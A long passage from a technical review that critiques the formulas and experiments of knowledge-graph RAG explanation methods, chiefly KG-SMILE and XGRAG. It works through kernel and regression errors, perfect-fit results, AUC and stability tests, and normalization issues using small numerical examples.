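Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues write that the ordinary Wasserstein distance tended to pick out nodes with the "opposite influence" on the answer, so they switched to its inverse. A change of sign probably explains this.

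Suppose the mask has a 1 for each triple that the program keeps. Deleting an important triple changes the answer a lot, so keeping it makes the distance smaller and its coefficient is negative. If the response score is a similarity, keeping the triple raises the score and the coefficient is positive. The signs reverse again if the mask has a 1 for each deletion:

| The mask has a 1 for | Response score is a similarity | Response score is a distance |
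|---|---|---|
| Each triple kept | Positive | Negative |
| Each triple deleted | Negative | Positive |

The entries give the sign of an important triple's coefficient. When 1 means "kept", sorting distance-based coefficients from highest to lowest puts the most important triples at the bottom. The same applies to gSMILE, whose response score is a distance.

Multiplying the coefficients by −1 would fix this. Taking a reciprocal does something more, because it bends the scale. The paper doesn't give its formula for the inverse, but a common choice is $1/(1+W)$. (The simpler $1/W$ would be infinite whenever the answer stayed the same.) Suppose each of two triples adds 1 to the distance when the program deletes it:

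| Triples deleted | Distance $W$ | Similarity $1/(1+W)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both | 2 | 0.33 |

The distances are additive, so a linear surrogate fits them perfectly. Converting them to similarities creates an interaction that wasn't in the original measurements, since the first deletion lowers the similarity by 0.50 and the other by only 0.17.

In KG-SMILE's experiments, this bending was probably negligible. The paper reports five measures of the surrogate's error under Bayesian ridge regression, and all five are the same to three digits for the distance and its inverse. That would happen if the inverse only flips the signs of the surrogate's coefficients, either because the software subtracts the distance from a constant or because the distances are so small that $1/(1+W)$ is almost exactly $1-W$.

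The paper also argues that the inverse gives richer information about rare but influential entities. But each quantity can be calculated from the other, so the inverse seems to add no information.

### A kernel that favours damaged graphs

The kernel weight should be largest when the reduced graph is most like the original. The formula in the paper (Equation 12) is

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{C_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

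where $C_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two graphs. SMILE and gSMILE have a distance in this position. With a similarity there, the weight falls as the graphs become more alike. The standard form would use a distance such as $1-C_i$:

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-C_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the two formulas give these weights:

| Cosine similarity to the original graph | Weight as printed | Weight with $1-C_i$ |
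|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The printed kernel gives the least weight to the intact graph, the one that produced the answer under explanation.

In the Vela example, the direct statement had a coefficient of 0.19 with a kernel that divides a mask's weight by 9 for each deletion. If each deletion multiplies the weight by 9 instead, that coefficient rises to 0.99 and the others stay the same. The regression then describes an almost empty graph, where the direct statement is enough by itself and the two halves of the route through the lab are rarely present together.

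Reversing the kernel distorts the scores most when the answer depends on a chain of facts. If the direct statement isn't in the graph, the answer needs both halves of the route, and reversing the kernel lowers the coefficient of each half from 0.9 to 0.1. A method meant to explain answers that combine several facts would then assign almost no importance to any of them.

The practical effect of this reversal depends on $\sigma$, which the paper describes only as a scaling parameter. If $\sigma$ is 1 and all the similarities lie between 0.8 and 1, the printed weights range only from 0.37 to 0.53, so it would make little difference.

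### Weights in the wrong place

The paper's regression model (Equation 13) is

$$S_i=\beta_0+\beta_1W_{i1}P_{i1}+\dots+\beta_kW_{ik}P_{ik}+\epsilon_i$$

$S_i$ is the answer similarity in run $i$, the $P$ terms describe the perturbation, the $W$ terms are now weights, where earlier they were distances, and $\epsilon_i$ is the error. The loss function is the unweighted average of the squared errors, so every run counts equally. In LIME's weighted regression, which gSMILE also uses, the weights multiply the squared errors, not the mask.

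The difference is easiest to see when the effects are additive. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 when triples $a$ and $b$ are both deleted, 0.6 when only one is deleted, and 1 when both are kept. Each triple contributes 0.4, and the standard regression recovers this value whatever the weights are.

Now apply the printed model. Let the weight be 1 for the full graph, 0.5 after deleting $a$ and 0.9 after deleting $b$, perhaps because $a$ makes more difference to the graph's embedding. (The weight after deleting both is irrelevant, since it multiplies zeros.) The regression sees these values:

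| Triples kept | Value for $a$ | Value for $b$ | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Only $a$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The coefficients are 0.30 for $a$ and 0.46 for $b$, although the triples have the same effect. When only $b$ is left, its value is just 0.5, so the regression has to give it a larger coefficient to fit the same similarity. $R^2$ is still 0.94, so checking the fit would do little to reveal this error.

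The mistake may come from misapplying a legitimate shortcut. Weighted regression gives the same result as multiplying each run's perturbation terms, its answer similarity and the 1 that stands for the intercept by the square root of the run's weight, then fitting an ordinary regression. The printed model multiplies only the perturbation terms, and it uses the full weight instead of the square root.

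These may well be errors in the write-up rather than in the software. Dehghani and Aslansefat co-wrote both the KG-SMILE and gSMILE papers, and the gSMILE paper gives the standard kernel and loss function. Regression libraries also normally take weights as a separate input and apply them correctly. Confirming what the program calculated would require the code used for the experiments. The KG-SMILE paper names a public code repository called XGRAG, which is unrelated to the XGRAG method of Li and colleagues. The group's general SMILE package on PyPI, xwhy, is not the code used for the experiments. Anyone who reimplements KG-SMILE should use the standard forms.

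### Twenty perturbations

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tried 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 perturbations and concluded that 20 gave the best balance between accuracy and efficiency. They cite another work there but give no results for the other four settings, so a reader can't tell how much accuracy they gave up.

Whether 20 runs are enough depends on how many components the regression scores. The paper doesn't state this number directly, but it reports $R^2$ with and without an adjustment for the number of coefficients. In the one case where these figures aren't rounded to exactly 1, they imply between 6 and 12 scored components, if the regression used 20 runs. This suggests that the regression scored the ten parts of the graph rather than every triple. It would then have fitted 11 values (ten coefficients and an intercept) to 20 runs. With 19 or more triples scored separately, it could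 have fitted almost any set of 20 answers perfectly.

In the gSMILE paper, the surrogate's errors for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 were generally smallest with 256 perturbations, while the weighted errors for Claude 2.1 were smallest with 64. $R^2$ was highest with 32 for all three models, but that doesn't justify using so few, because a regression on few runs can fit their random variation. Dehghani and colleagues suggest 64 to 128 as a compromise, which is several times as many as KG-SMILE uses.

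### Colouring the graph

The final picture colours nodes and edges more intensely the more they contribute to the answer, and a colour bar gives the scale. But the program deletes triples, and the paper doesn't explain how a triple's coefficient becomes a score for its two entities.

There are several ways to combine triple coefficients into a score for an entity, and they can give different pictures. If an entity belongs to two triples with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2, adding them gives 0.5, averaging gives 0.25 and taking the larger gives 0.3. Under addition, an entity with many connections can become the darkest node even if none of its triples matters much. If the regression scored whole parts of the graph, every node and edge in a part would share one coefficient, and the colours couldn't show which triple in it mattered.

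## KG-SMILE: what its experiments measured

The experiments on KG-SMILE don't show that its scores are accurate, so the errors in its published formulas remain a concern. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested the method on the diabetes graph with ten questions and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They conclude that its explanations are stable and agree with human judgement, but most of the tests don't measure whether a highly scored triple influenced the answer, and some of the figures contradict each other.

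### A fit with no error

The fidelity test compares the surrogate's predictions with the answer similarities from the perturbed graphs. KG-SMILE compared answers in five ways: cosine similarity, Wasserstein distance, its inverse, and cosine combined with each of the two Wasserstein measures. It used each with two kinds of regression. $R^2$ was 1.00 in nine of the ten configurations and 0.99999998 in the tenth.

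For ordinary linear regression, the mean squared error was between $6\times10^{-32}$ and $1.2\times10^{-30}$. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so the gap between neighboring values just below 1 is about $1.1\times10^{-16}$. The surrogate's average error was two to nine times this gap. If one of 20 predictions had been wrong by 0.001, the mean squared error would have been $5\times10^{-8}$, more than $10^{22}$ times larger.

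The remaining errors are therefore rounding errors, and the regression passes through every measured score, which statisticians call interpolation. Such a close fit is unusual for measurements of a language model's answers. Dehghani and colleagues got a weighted $R^2$ of only about 0.7 with gSMILE.

One possible explanation is that the regression had at least as many free parameters as distinct masks and so could fit any scores exactly, as in the four-mask Vela example. The KG-SMILE paper gives neither number. Its adjusted $R^2$ implies 6 to 12 coefficients, which are too few to guarantee a perfect fit to 20 different masks, but the program may have repeated some masks. If each run deleted only one of the graph's ten parts, the 20 runs would contain at most ten distinct masks, and ten coefficients with an intercept can fit those exactly.

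The answers may also have depended on very little of the graph. For a later test, the researchers used GraphQAChain, a component of the open-source toolkit LangChain. It has a language model list the entities in the question, looks up the triples attached to them, and puts only those triples in the prompt, so deleting any other triple leaves the prompt unchanged. If the fidelity test used this component and a question about one part of the graph, the answer similarity might have had only two values, say 1 with that part and 0.4 without it. A linear surrogate would then fit all 1,024 possible masks exactly, with a coefficient of 0.6 for that part and 0 for the others.

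If the answer depended on one part, the scores are correct and the perfect fit is real. But if the regression had too few distinct masks, it could have fit perfectly whether or not the scores were correct. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, but anyone with the original masks and answers could tell which is right by counting the distinct masks and the distinct answers.

The figures also can't show which way of comparing answers is best. Cosine similarity had a lower weighted squared error than the inverse Wasserstein distance ($7\times10^{-33}$ against $1.6\times10^{-31}$), but the researchers considered the gap negligible and chose Wasserstein. They were right to ignore the gap, because it is only rounding error. They also warn that cosine may fit the existing data well but generalize poorly to new perturbations. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to all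 ten configurations, since the paper reports no results on new perturbations for any of them.

### Agreement with marked nodes

For the accuracy test, the researchers marked the nodes that an explanation of each answer should highlight, then checked whether KG-SMILE gave those nodes the highest scores. They measured this with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked node scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half:

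$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|M|\,|U|}\sum_{m\in M}\sum_{u\in U}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_m>s_u]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_m=s_u]\Big)$$

Here $M$ and $U$ are the sets of marked and unmarked nodes, $s$ is a node's score, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 1 means that every marked node outranks every unmarked one, and 0 means the reverse. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

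The test used two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At 0, the model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

| Subject of the question | AUC at temperature 0 | AUC at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin-like growth factor receptor binding | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Pancreatic serous cystadenocarcinoma | 1.00 | 1.00 |
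| Glucagon receptor activity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glucose binding | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Lifestyle changes to prevent neonatal diabetes | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Glucose 1-phosphate phosphorylation | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| UDP-glucose enzyme activity | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Where the gene SFT2D2 is expressed | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Diabetic peripheral angiopathy | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Molecular interactions in neonatal diabetes | 0.50 | 0.10 |
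| **Mean** | **0.878** | **0.744** |

Most of these values are multiples of 1/9, as we would expect if the researchers scored the ten parts of the graph and marked one as correct for each question. An AUC of 0.89 would then mean that one wrong part outranked the correct one, and 0.78 would mean that two did. If so, the test is fairly coarse, since it checks whether KG-SMILE finds the right region of the graph rather than the right triple.

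The two questions about neonatal diabetes account for much of the shortfall. Without them, the means are 0.97 and 0.86. A graph of drugs, genes and diseases probably doesn't contain lifestyle advice. If the system replied that it didn't know, regardless of which triples it had, every deletion would have had the same effect, every score would be equal, and the AUC would be exactly 0.50. Equal scores would correctly explain the answer, because no part of the graph influenced it, but the AUC wouldn't reflect that. The AUC of 0.10 is harder to explain this way, because it means that the marked nodes ranked close to the bottom.

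The set of questions also seems to have changed between tests. The paper's discussion gives AUCs of 0.89 and 0.56 at temperature 1 for two questions about the drugs flurandrenolide and insulin tregopil, but neither question is in its table of ten. The stability test includes both drugs but not the neonatal questions. Replacing the neonatal questions with the drug questions would raise the mean AUC at temperature 1 from 0.744 to 0.835.

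Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues conclude that at temperature 1 the model shifts its attention to less relevant nodes, and they recommend a low temperature where explanations matter, as in healthcare. The recommendation is sensible, but the scores may be lower only because they are noisier. At temperature 1 the answer's wording can change even when the graph does not, and the regression then attributes the change to whichever parts happened to be missing. Repeating each question with the intact graph would have separated this noise from a real shift in attention.

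As with the human marks used to test RAG-Ex, even a perfect AUC would not show that the marked nodes influenced the model. A text search would often find the same nodes. For the question "What is glucose binding?", a program that highlights any node called "glucose binding" might well get an AUC of 1 without deleting a triple or running a language model. The paper doesn't compare KG-SMILE with a simple baseline like this, so we can't tell how much the deletions and the regression added.

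### Correlation with benchmark accuracy

The paper defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects how the model really works. To measure this, the researchers correlated the AUC for each of the ten prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on outside benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The paper gives two sets of results:

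| Source in the paper | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.933 | 0.070 |
| Table | 0.976 | 0.846 |

The text cites the table as a summary of the same results, so at least one set of results must be wrong. The discrepancy is small at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the results in the text indicate almost no relationship, while those in the table indicate a strong one.

It is also unclear where ten different accuracies could have come from, and the paper doesn't list them. A benchmark normally gives a model one score for a whole set of questions. If all ten prompts had the same score, the correlation would be undefined, because its formula would divide by zero.

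The design makes slightly more sense in the gSMILE paper, where Dehghani and colleagues compared three models, each with its own published accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.994 between accuracy and the area under the curve. But two of the models had almost the same accuracy (0.70 and 0.69) and the same area (0.84), while Claude 2.1 was higher on both (0.79 and 0.88), so the result amounts to one model scoring higher than two others. With only three points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time.

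The main problem is that neither quantity in this correlation depends on whether deleting a highly scored component changes the answer, and more data wouldn't solve that. Accuracy measures how often the model is right, and AUC measures how well the scores match the marks. A model that answers every question from memory could have high accuracy, and an explanation method that highlights the entities in each question could have a high AUC, even if deleting those entities never changed an answer.

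The correlation can also penalize faithful explanations. In the pulmonary hypoplasia example, the model gave the wrong answer, and deleting one node corrected it. A high score for that node would be faithful, because the node caused the wrong answer. But an expert marking the nodes that support the correct answer might leave it out, which would lower the AUC.

A direct test of the scores would be to delete the highest-scoring component and check whether the answer changes more than it does after a random deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a similar test for text. KG-SMILE already deletes random sets of triples and records the answers, so its software could run this test with almost no modification.

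### Stability when the graph gains a triple

The stability test adds one triple to the graph, explains the answer again and compares the components that the two explanations highlight. The measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the first explanation highlights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the second highlights $b$, $c$ and $d$, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

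KG-SMILE tested stability by adding ten triples to the graph, one at a time. At temperature 1, the overlap was 1.00 for five triples and between 0.70 and 0.90 for the others. At temperature 0, it was 1.00 for nine. KG-SMILE concludes that explanations are more stable at temperature 0 and that randomness makes them more sensitive to small changes in the graph.

The remaining triple contradicts this pattern. Adding (insulin-like growth factor receptor binding, associated with, type 1 diabetes) gave an overlap of 0.10 at temperature 0 and 1.00 at temperature 1. The 0.10 is the lowest value in the table by a wide margin, and it brings the average at temperature 0 down to 0.91, the same as at temperature 1. The paper doesn't comment on this value, which may be a misprint for 1.00. If so, the paper's conclusion would hold.

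The figure, if correct, may not indicate a failure. The question is what insulin-like growth factor receptor binding is associated with, and the new triple answers it. An explanation probably should change when the graph gains a fact that answers the question. Some of the other additions are less relevant, such as a treatment for a disease when the question is what the disease is associated with. A good stability test would separate these cases and require high overlap only for the irrelevant additions. The paper also claims that adding triples unrelated to the entity in the question can change explanations at temperature 1, but all ten added triples start from an entity named in one of the questions.

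All 20 overlap values are multiples of 0.1, which raises a further doubt. If the explanations are sets chosen from the ten parts of the graph, an overlap of 0.9 is possible only if each explanation highlights at least nine parts, and 0.7 only if each highlights at least seven. Explanations that highlight nearly everything would be of little use. The program may instead have counted the parts on which the two explanations agreed, including those that neither highlighted. Two explanations that each highlight a single, different part would then score 0.8, although their Jaccard overlap would be 0.

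gSMILE's version of the test added a token to the end of each of ten prompts. The average overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two models. KG-SMILE's average of 0.91 may mean that graph explanations are more stable than prompt explanations, but it could also result from the way the program compared the explanations.

### Repeated runs and run times

For the consistency test, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues made small changes across the graph and ran the system 50 times. They report that its responses varied very little in all ten parts, and least in part 1, but give no variances. The gSMILE paper gives standard deviations for one question explained ten times, with 64 perturbations each time: 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1.

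The meaning of the KG-SMILE result depends on what the researchers measured. If the importance scores stayed almost the same over 50 runs, the method is repeatable. If instead the model's answers hardly changed when the graph did, the result is less encouraging, because no part of the graph had much influence and the importance scores describe very small differences. The paper's wording suggests the second reading, since it refers throughout to the model's responses.

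The paper also compares the time taken by each configuration for 20 perturbations on Google Colab, a service for running code online:

| Way of comparing answers | Bayesian ridge (seconds) | Linear regression (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 25.01 | 25.60 |
| Inverse Wasserstein | 20.02 | 25.20 |
| Inverse Wasserstein and cosine | 23.32 | 23.43 |
| Wasserstein | 27.02 | 25.68 |
| Wasserstein and cosine | 18.18 | 17.17 |

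In the table, the slowest time, 27.02 seconds, belongs to the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and the inverse Wasserstein distance was faster than the ordinary one with both regressions. The paper's text instead attributes the 27.02 seconds to the inverse distance and presents the slowness as a trade-off for a better explanation.

The differences in time probably have little to do with the choice of measure. Calculating both Wasserstein and cosine should take at least as long as Wasserstein alone, but it took over eight seconds less. Delays in getting answers from the language model are a more likely cause, since fitting a regression to 20 runs takes a small fraction of a second. The more useful result is that an explanation took less than half a minute, or about 1.3 seconds per perturbation.

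### Rephrased questions and longer chains

The system sometimes replied that it didn't know, even when the graph contained the answer. To prevent this, the researchers had a program rephrase each question in several ways and send every version through GraphQAChain. The program discarded the replies that expressed uncertainty and used the embeddings of the rest to combine them into one answer.

With this procedure, KG-SMILE still highlighted the relevant part of the graph but also gave weight to more of the other nodes. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues say this reduces explainability. They illustrate the effect with a coloured graph but don't report how much the scores spread.

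A wider spread could accurately reflect how the system works. Versions of a question that name different entities retrieve different triples, so more of the graph can contribute to the combined answer. If a deletion causes one version to fail, the filter discards that reply and the program relies on the others, so the deleted triple seems to matter less than if the question were asked only once. But rephrasing could also add noise, because each version may produce slightly different wording. The spread would look similar in either case, and only further deletions could distinguish these explanations.

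Another demonstration uses a question that requires several facts. It asks which disease is associated with glucose binding through neurofibrillary tangles, and how this connects to a condition related to calcium-release channel activity. Asked directly, the system said that it didn't have enough information. The researchers then had a program extract a chain of triples from the graph and put it in the prompt:

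- (glucose binding, expression present, neurofibrillary tangles)
- (neurofibrillary tangles, associated with, disease)
- (disease, associated with, calcium-release channel activity)

KG-SMILE highlighted several nodes as important to the answer. The paper shows the coloured graph but does not report how well the linear surrogate fit for this question, even though linear surrogates have trouble with chains like this one. The question asks for a particular disease, but the printed chain has only the word "disease", so the model would have had to find the name elsewhere in the prompt, recall it from training or leave it out.

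The paper's last experiment compares the system's answers with those of two other language models, Mistral and MedAlpaca, and doesn't test explanations. On a combined measure of meaning and shared concepts, the average similarity to Mistral was 0.32 at temperature 0 and 0.47 at temperature 1. For MedAlpaca it was about 0.02 at both temperatures, although a figure of 0.617 appears in the text but not in the table. Two answers to the same question rarely have a similarity as low as 0.02, so some of MedAlpaca's replies may have been empty or unusable.

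### Testing the surrogate on new deletions

Running every possible mask would settle most of these doubts. If KG-SMILE scores the ten parts of the graph, there are only 1,024 masks. At 1.3 seconds each, they would take about 22 minutes per question, or less than four hours for all ten questions.

The experimenter would work at temperature 0 and begin by running the intact graph several times, to check that the answer stays the same. After running every mask, the experimenter would choose 20 distinct ones at random, fit the regression to those and predict the response scores for the other 1,004. The fit on these held-out masks is

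$$R^2_{\text{held-out}}=1-\frac{\sum_{i\in H}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_{i\in H}(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $H$ is the set of held-out masks, $y_i$ is the measured score, $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average measured score over $H$. If an answer depends on only one part of the graph, this should be close to 1. If the published $R^2$ came from having too few distinct masks, it could be far lower, and it would be negative if the surrogate predicted worse than a constant equal to the average.

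The same figure would be worth calculating separately for the held-out masks that delete only one or two parts, since these are closest to the graph that produced the original answer. There are 55 such masks in all. The ten single deletions would also show whether removing the highest-scoring part changes the answer more than removing any other. If KG-SMILE scores triples instead of parts, running every mask is impossible, but 100 new random masks per question would give a useful estimate and take about two minutes.

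## XGRAG: scoring each entity and relation by a single deletion

XGRAG, which Li and colleagues at Deutsche Bank published in April 2026, deletes one component at a time, as KGRAG-Ex does. KGRAG-Ex only records whether a multiple-choice answer changes, whereas XGRAG explains free-text answers and gives each component a graded score. It fits no regression, so it avoids the risk of a surrogate that describes the model badly. But like all methods that delete single components, it gives low scores to facts that can replace each other, as in the Vela example.

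### From documents to scores

XGRAG explains answers from LightRAG, an open-source system that builds its own knowledge graph. In *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads documents in chunks, extracts the entities and relations, and writes a short description of each. When a user asks a question, the model picks out specific and general keywords. A program matches the specific keywords with entities and the general ones with relations, then adds the immediate neighbours of the matches.

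A graph built this way can have several nodes for the same thing, such as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch". If XGRAG deleted one of these, the model could still use the others, and all three would get low scores. Li and colleagues therefore merge near-duplicates first, by linking entities whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and replacing each linked group with a single node.

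The model answers the question from the merged subgraph, then answers again after each perturbation. XGRAG can delete a node along with its edges, delete one edge, or replace a name with a synonym. Let $a_0$ be the original answer, $a_p$ the answer after perturbing component $p$, and $e(\cdot)$ the embedding of a text. The raw importance of $p$ is

$$\text{Imp}(p)=1-\cos\big(e(a_0),e(a_p)\big)$$

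and the final score divides this by the largest raw importance for the same question:

$$\text{Imp}_{\text{norm}}(p)=\frac{\text{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'}\text{Imp}(p')}$$

Deleting an entity may not remove all information about it from the prompt. LightRAG normally puts its written descriptions in the prompt, and a description of one character may mention another. Unless the program also edits those descriptions, the model can still read about the deleted entity, and the entity's score will be too low.

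### Dividing by the largest score

Dividing by the maximum always gives the top component a score of 1, even if no deletion changed the answer much. Suppose XGRAG deletes three components for each of two questions:

| Question | Deleted | Similarity to the original answer | Raw importance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $a$ | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| First | $b$ | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.19 |
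| First | $c$ | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.06 |
| Second | $d$ | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| Second | $e$ | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| Second | $f$ | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues classify a component as important if its final score is above 0.5. By this rule $e$ is important and $b$ is not, although deleting $b$ changed the answer ten times as much. In the second question the model may simply have rephrased an answer it knew from training, but a user who sees only the final scores can't tell. If no deletion changes the answer, the formula divides zero by zero.

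The division can also magnify noise. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining variation occurs when the model is almost undecided between two options. If the graph had no influence on an answer, one such random difference could be the largest change for that question and so get a score of 1.

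Reporting the raw scores as well would solve most of this, especially alongside how much the answer changes when the model answers twice from the intact graph. In their tests of AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues instead count a source as important only if a statistical test identifies its leave-one-out effect as an outlier, so a question can have no important sources.

### Keeping the wording constant

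Because cosine similarity reacts to any change in wording, Li and colleagues try to prevent changes unrelated to the deleted fact. LightRAG's default prompt asks for headings and a list of up to five references. If a deletion changed that list, the similarity would fall even if the answer itself stayed the same. The XGRAG prompt leaves out the headings and references and tells the model not to vary its opening sentence. Li and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, although one chart caption gives 0.1. They report that a low temperature gave more accurate explanations.

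They also remove the excerpts from the original documents that LightRAG normally adds to the prompt, since a fact deleted from the graph could still be in an excerpt. Guo and colleagues had already found that the excerpts add little. They used a language model to compare LightRAG's answers with those of ordinary text retrieval on four collections of textbooks. The model rated LightRAG's answers better for 60% to 85% of the questions with the excerpts and 56% to 84% without them.

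These precautions are sensible, but the explanation then describes the modified system. An entity that matters when the model has only the graph may not matter in a standard LightRAG installation, where the same fact is also in an excerpt. To explain that installation's answers, a developer would have to delete the fact from both the graph and the excerpt.

### The cost of an explanation

Li and colleagues estimate the total cost as

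$$C_{\text{XGRAG}}=C_{\text{baseline}}+\sum_{p}C_p\approx N_p\times C_{\text{invoke}}$$

where $N_p$ is the number of nodes or edges, depending on which the program deletes, and $C_{\text{invoke}}$ is the cost of running the retrieval system once. A subgraph with 21 nodes and 15 edges therefore takes 22 answers to score the nodes, including the original answer, or 16 to score the edges.

For $C_{\text{invoke}}$ they use figures from Guo and colleagues: one call and fewer than 100 tokens for LightRAG, compared with about 610,000 tokens for GraphRAG, an earlier system that reads hundreds of summaries for each question. They conclude that XGRAG would be infeasible with GraphRAG. However, the 100 tokens cover only the keywords and the retrieval, which XGRAG does once. For each deletion, XGRAG generates a new answer from a prompt that contains nearly the whole subgraph, so each deletion probably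 uses far more than 100 tokens. GraphRAG's retrieval might also need to run only once, although deleting an entity would mean rewriting every summary that mentions it.

### Similarity to the answer as the standard of truth

To test the scores, Li and colleagues need to know which components are truly important. They decide this by comparing the text of each component with the reference answer $a_q$:

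$$\text{rel}(p)=\cos\big(e(p),e(a_q)\big)$$

A component counts as relevant if this value is above 0.5. For example, one question asks what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle, a hedgehog in a Beatrix Potter story, set off to do, and the answer is "They set off to wash clothes." The node "Clothes" and the triple (Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle, has occupation, washerwoman) both count as relevant.

This standard involves no deletions, so it can't show whether the model used a component. It favours entities named in the answer and penalizes facts that connect the question to it. Take the Vela graph without the direct statement that she lives in Tamsk. The model needs both remaining links, from Vela to Orrin Lab and from Orrin Lab to Tamsk. If the reference answer is "Tamsk", the nodes probably compare as follows:

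| Node | Does deleting it lose the answer? | Does it resemble "Tamsk"? |
|---|---|---|
| Vela | Yes | No |
| Orrin Lab | Yes | No |
| Tamsk | Yes | Yes |
| Chess | No | No |

A perfectly faithful method would mark the first three nodes as important. Its recall, the share of relevant nodes it finds, would be 1, but its precision, the share of marked nodes that are relevant, would be 1/3. F1, taken here as their harmonic mean, would be 0.5. A text search for "Tamsk" would get a perfect F1 without running the model. If the reference answer were "Vela is based in Tamsk", Vela would probably count as relevant too, and the faithful method's F1 would rise to 0.8, but Orrin Lab would still count as an error.

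XGRAG's deletions measure influence, but its test is closer to a test of support, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution. It tests support poorly, because a triple can resemble an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used similarity to the response only as a baseline for other methods to beat. No method could beat that baseline in XGRAG's test, because a program that calculated $\text{rel}(p)$ and applied the same threshold would get every component right by definition.

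Facts can affect an answer even if they don't appear in its wording. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studies systems in which a language model explores the graph for itself and cites entities at the end. The cited entities were often necessary but not sufficient, because accurate answers could also depend on parts of the graph that the model didn't cite.

### Della's gift

Li and colleagues illustrate XGRAG with O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a poor couple buy each other Christmas presents. The question is "What material is the gift Della buys for Jim made out of?" and the answer is "Gold watch". LightRAG retrieved a subgraph of 21 nodes and 15 edges. Connecting 21 nodes takes at least 20 edges, so the subgraph has at least six separate pieces.

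XGRAG scored "Della" highest and "Gold Watch" second. Li and colleagues report that the model made up an answer without "Della" and answered incorrectly without "Gold Watch". They take this as evidence that XGRAG identifies the entities that caused the answer.

That may be so, but "Gold watch" is the wrong answer. The correct answer is "platinum", because in the story Jim already owns the gold watch and Della sells her hair to buy him a platinum chain for it. "Gold Watch" may therefore have a high score because it misled the model, like the middle node in the pulmonary hypoplasia question. To find the error, a user would need to know whether the chain was in the subgraph and what the model answered after each deletion, and a coloured graph doesn't make either clear.

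The user learns little from Della's high score, because the question names her. Deleting her node may leave the model unable to connect any question about her to the rest of the graph.

In this example, the standard of truth could also count XGRAG's top-ranked node, "Della", as a mistake, even though deleting it changed the answer the most. If the reference answer is "Gold watch", the node "Gold Watch" matches it exactly, while "Della" probably falls below the threshold.

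### The comparison with RAG-Ex

Li and colleagues compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex, which deletes words or sentences from text. They used questions about stories and articles from the NarrativeQA, FairytaleQA and TriviaQA datasets. Their appendix lists five sample questions for each of 13 documents, which include "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and an article on the 2007 Monaco Grand Prix.

Besides F1, they used two ranking measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank the method gives the most relevant component, so a component in second place contributes 0.5. Precision at 10% is the share of the top tenth of the method's ranking that is also in the top tenth by relevance. The last row of the table, added here, gives the precision that a random ranking would get on average in a long list.

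| Deleted unit | F1 | MRR | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (RAG-Ex) | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Sentences (RAG-Ex) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Nodes (XGRAG) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Edges (XGRAG) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result, a 14.81% improvement, is the relative gain from an F1 of 0.54 for words to 0.62 for nodes. The gain for edges over sentences is larger, from 0.34 to 0.52. Nodes did better than words on all metrics, but edges did worse than sentences in the top 10% (0.22 against 0.35) and the top 50% (0.48 against 0.54), and tied with them in the top 30%. This contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that XGRAG did better on all metrics at both levels.

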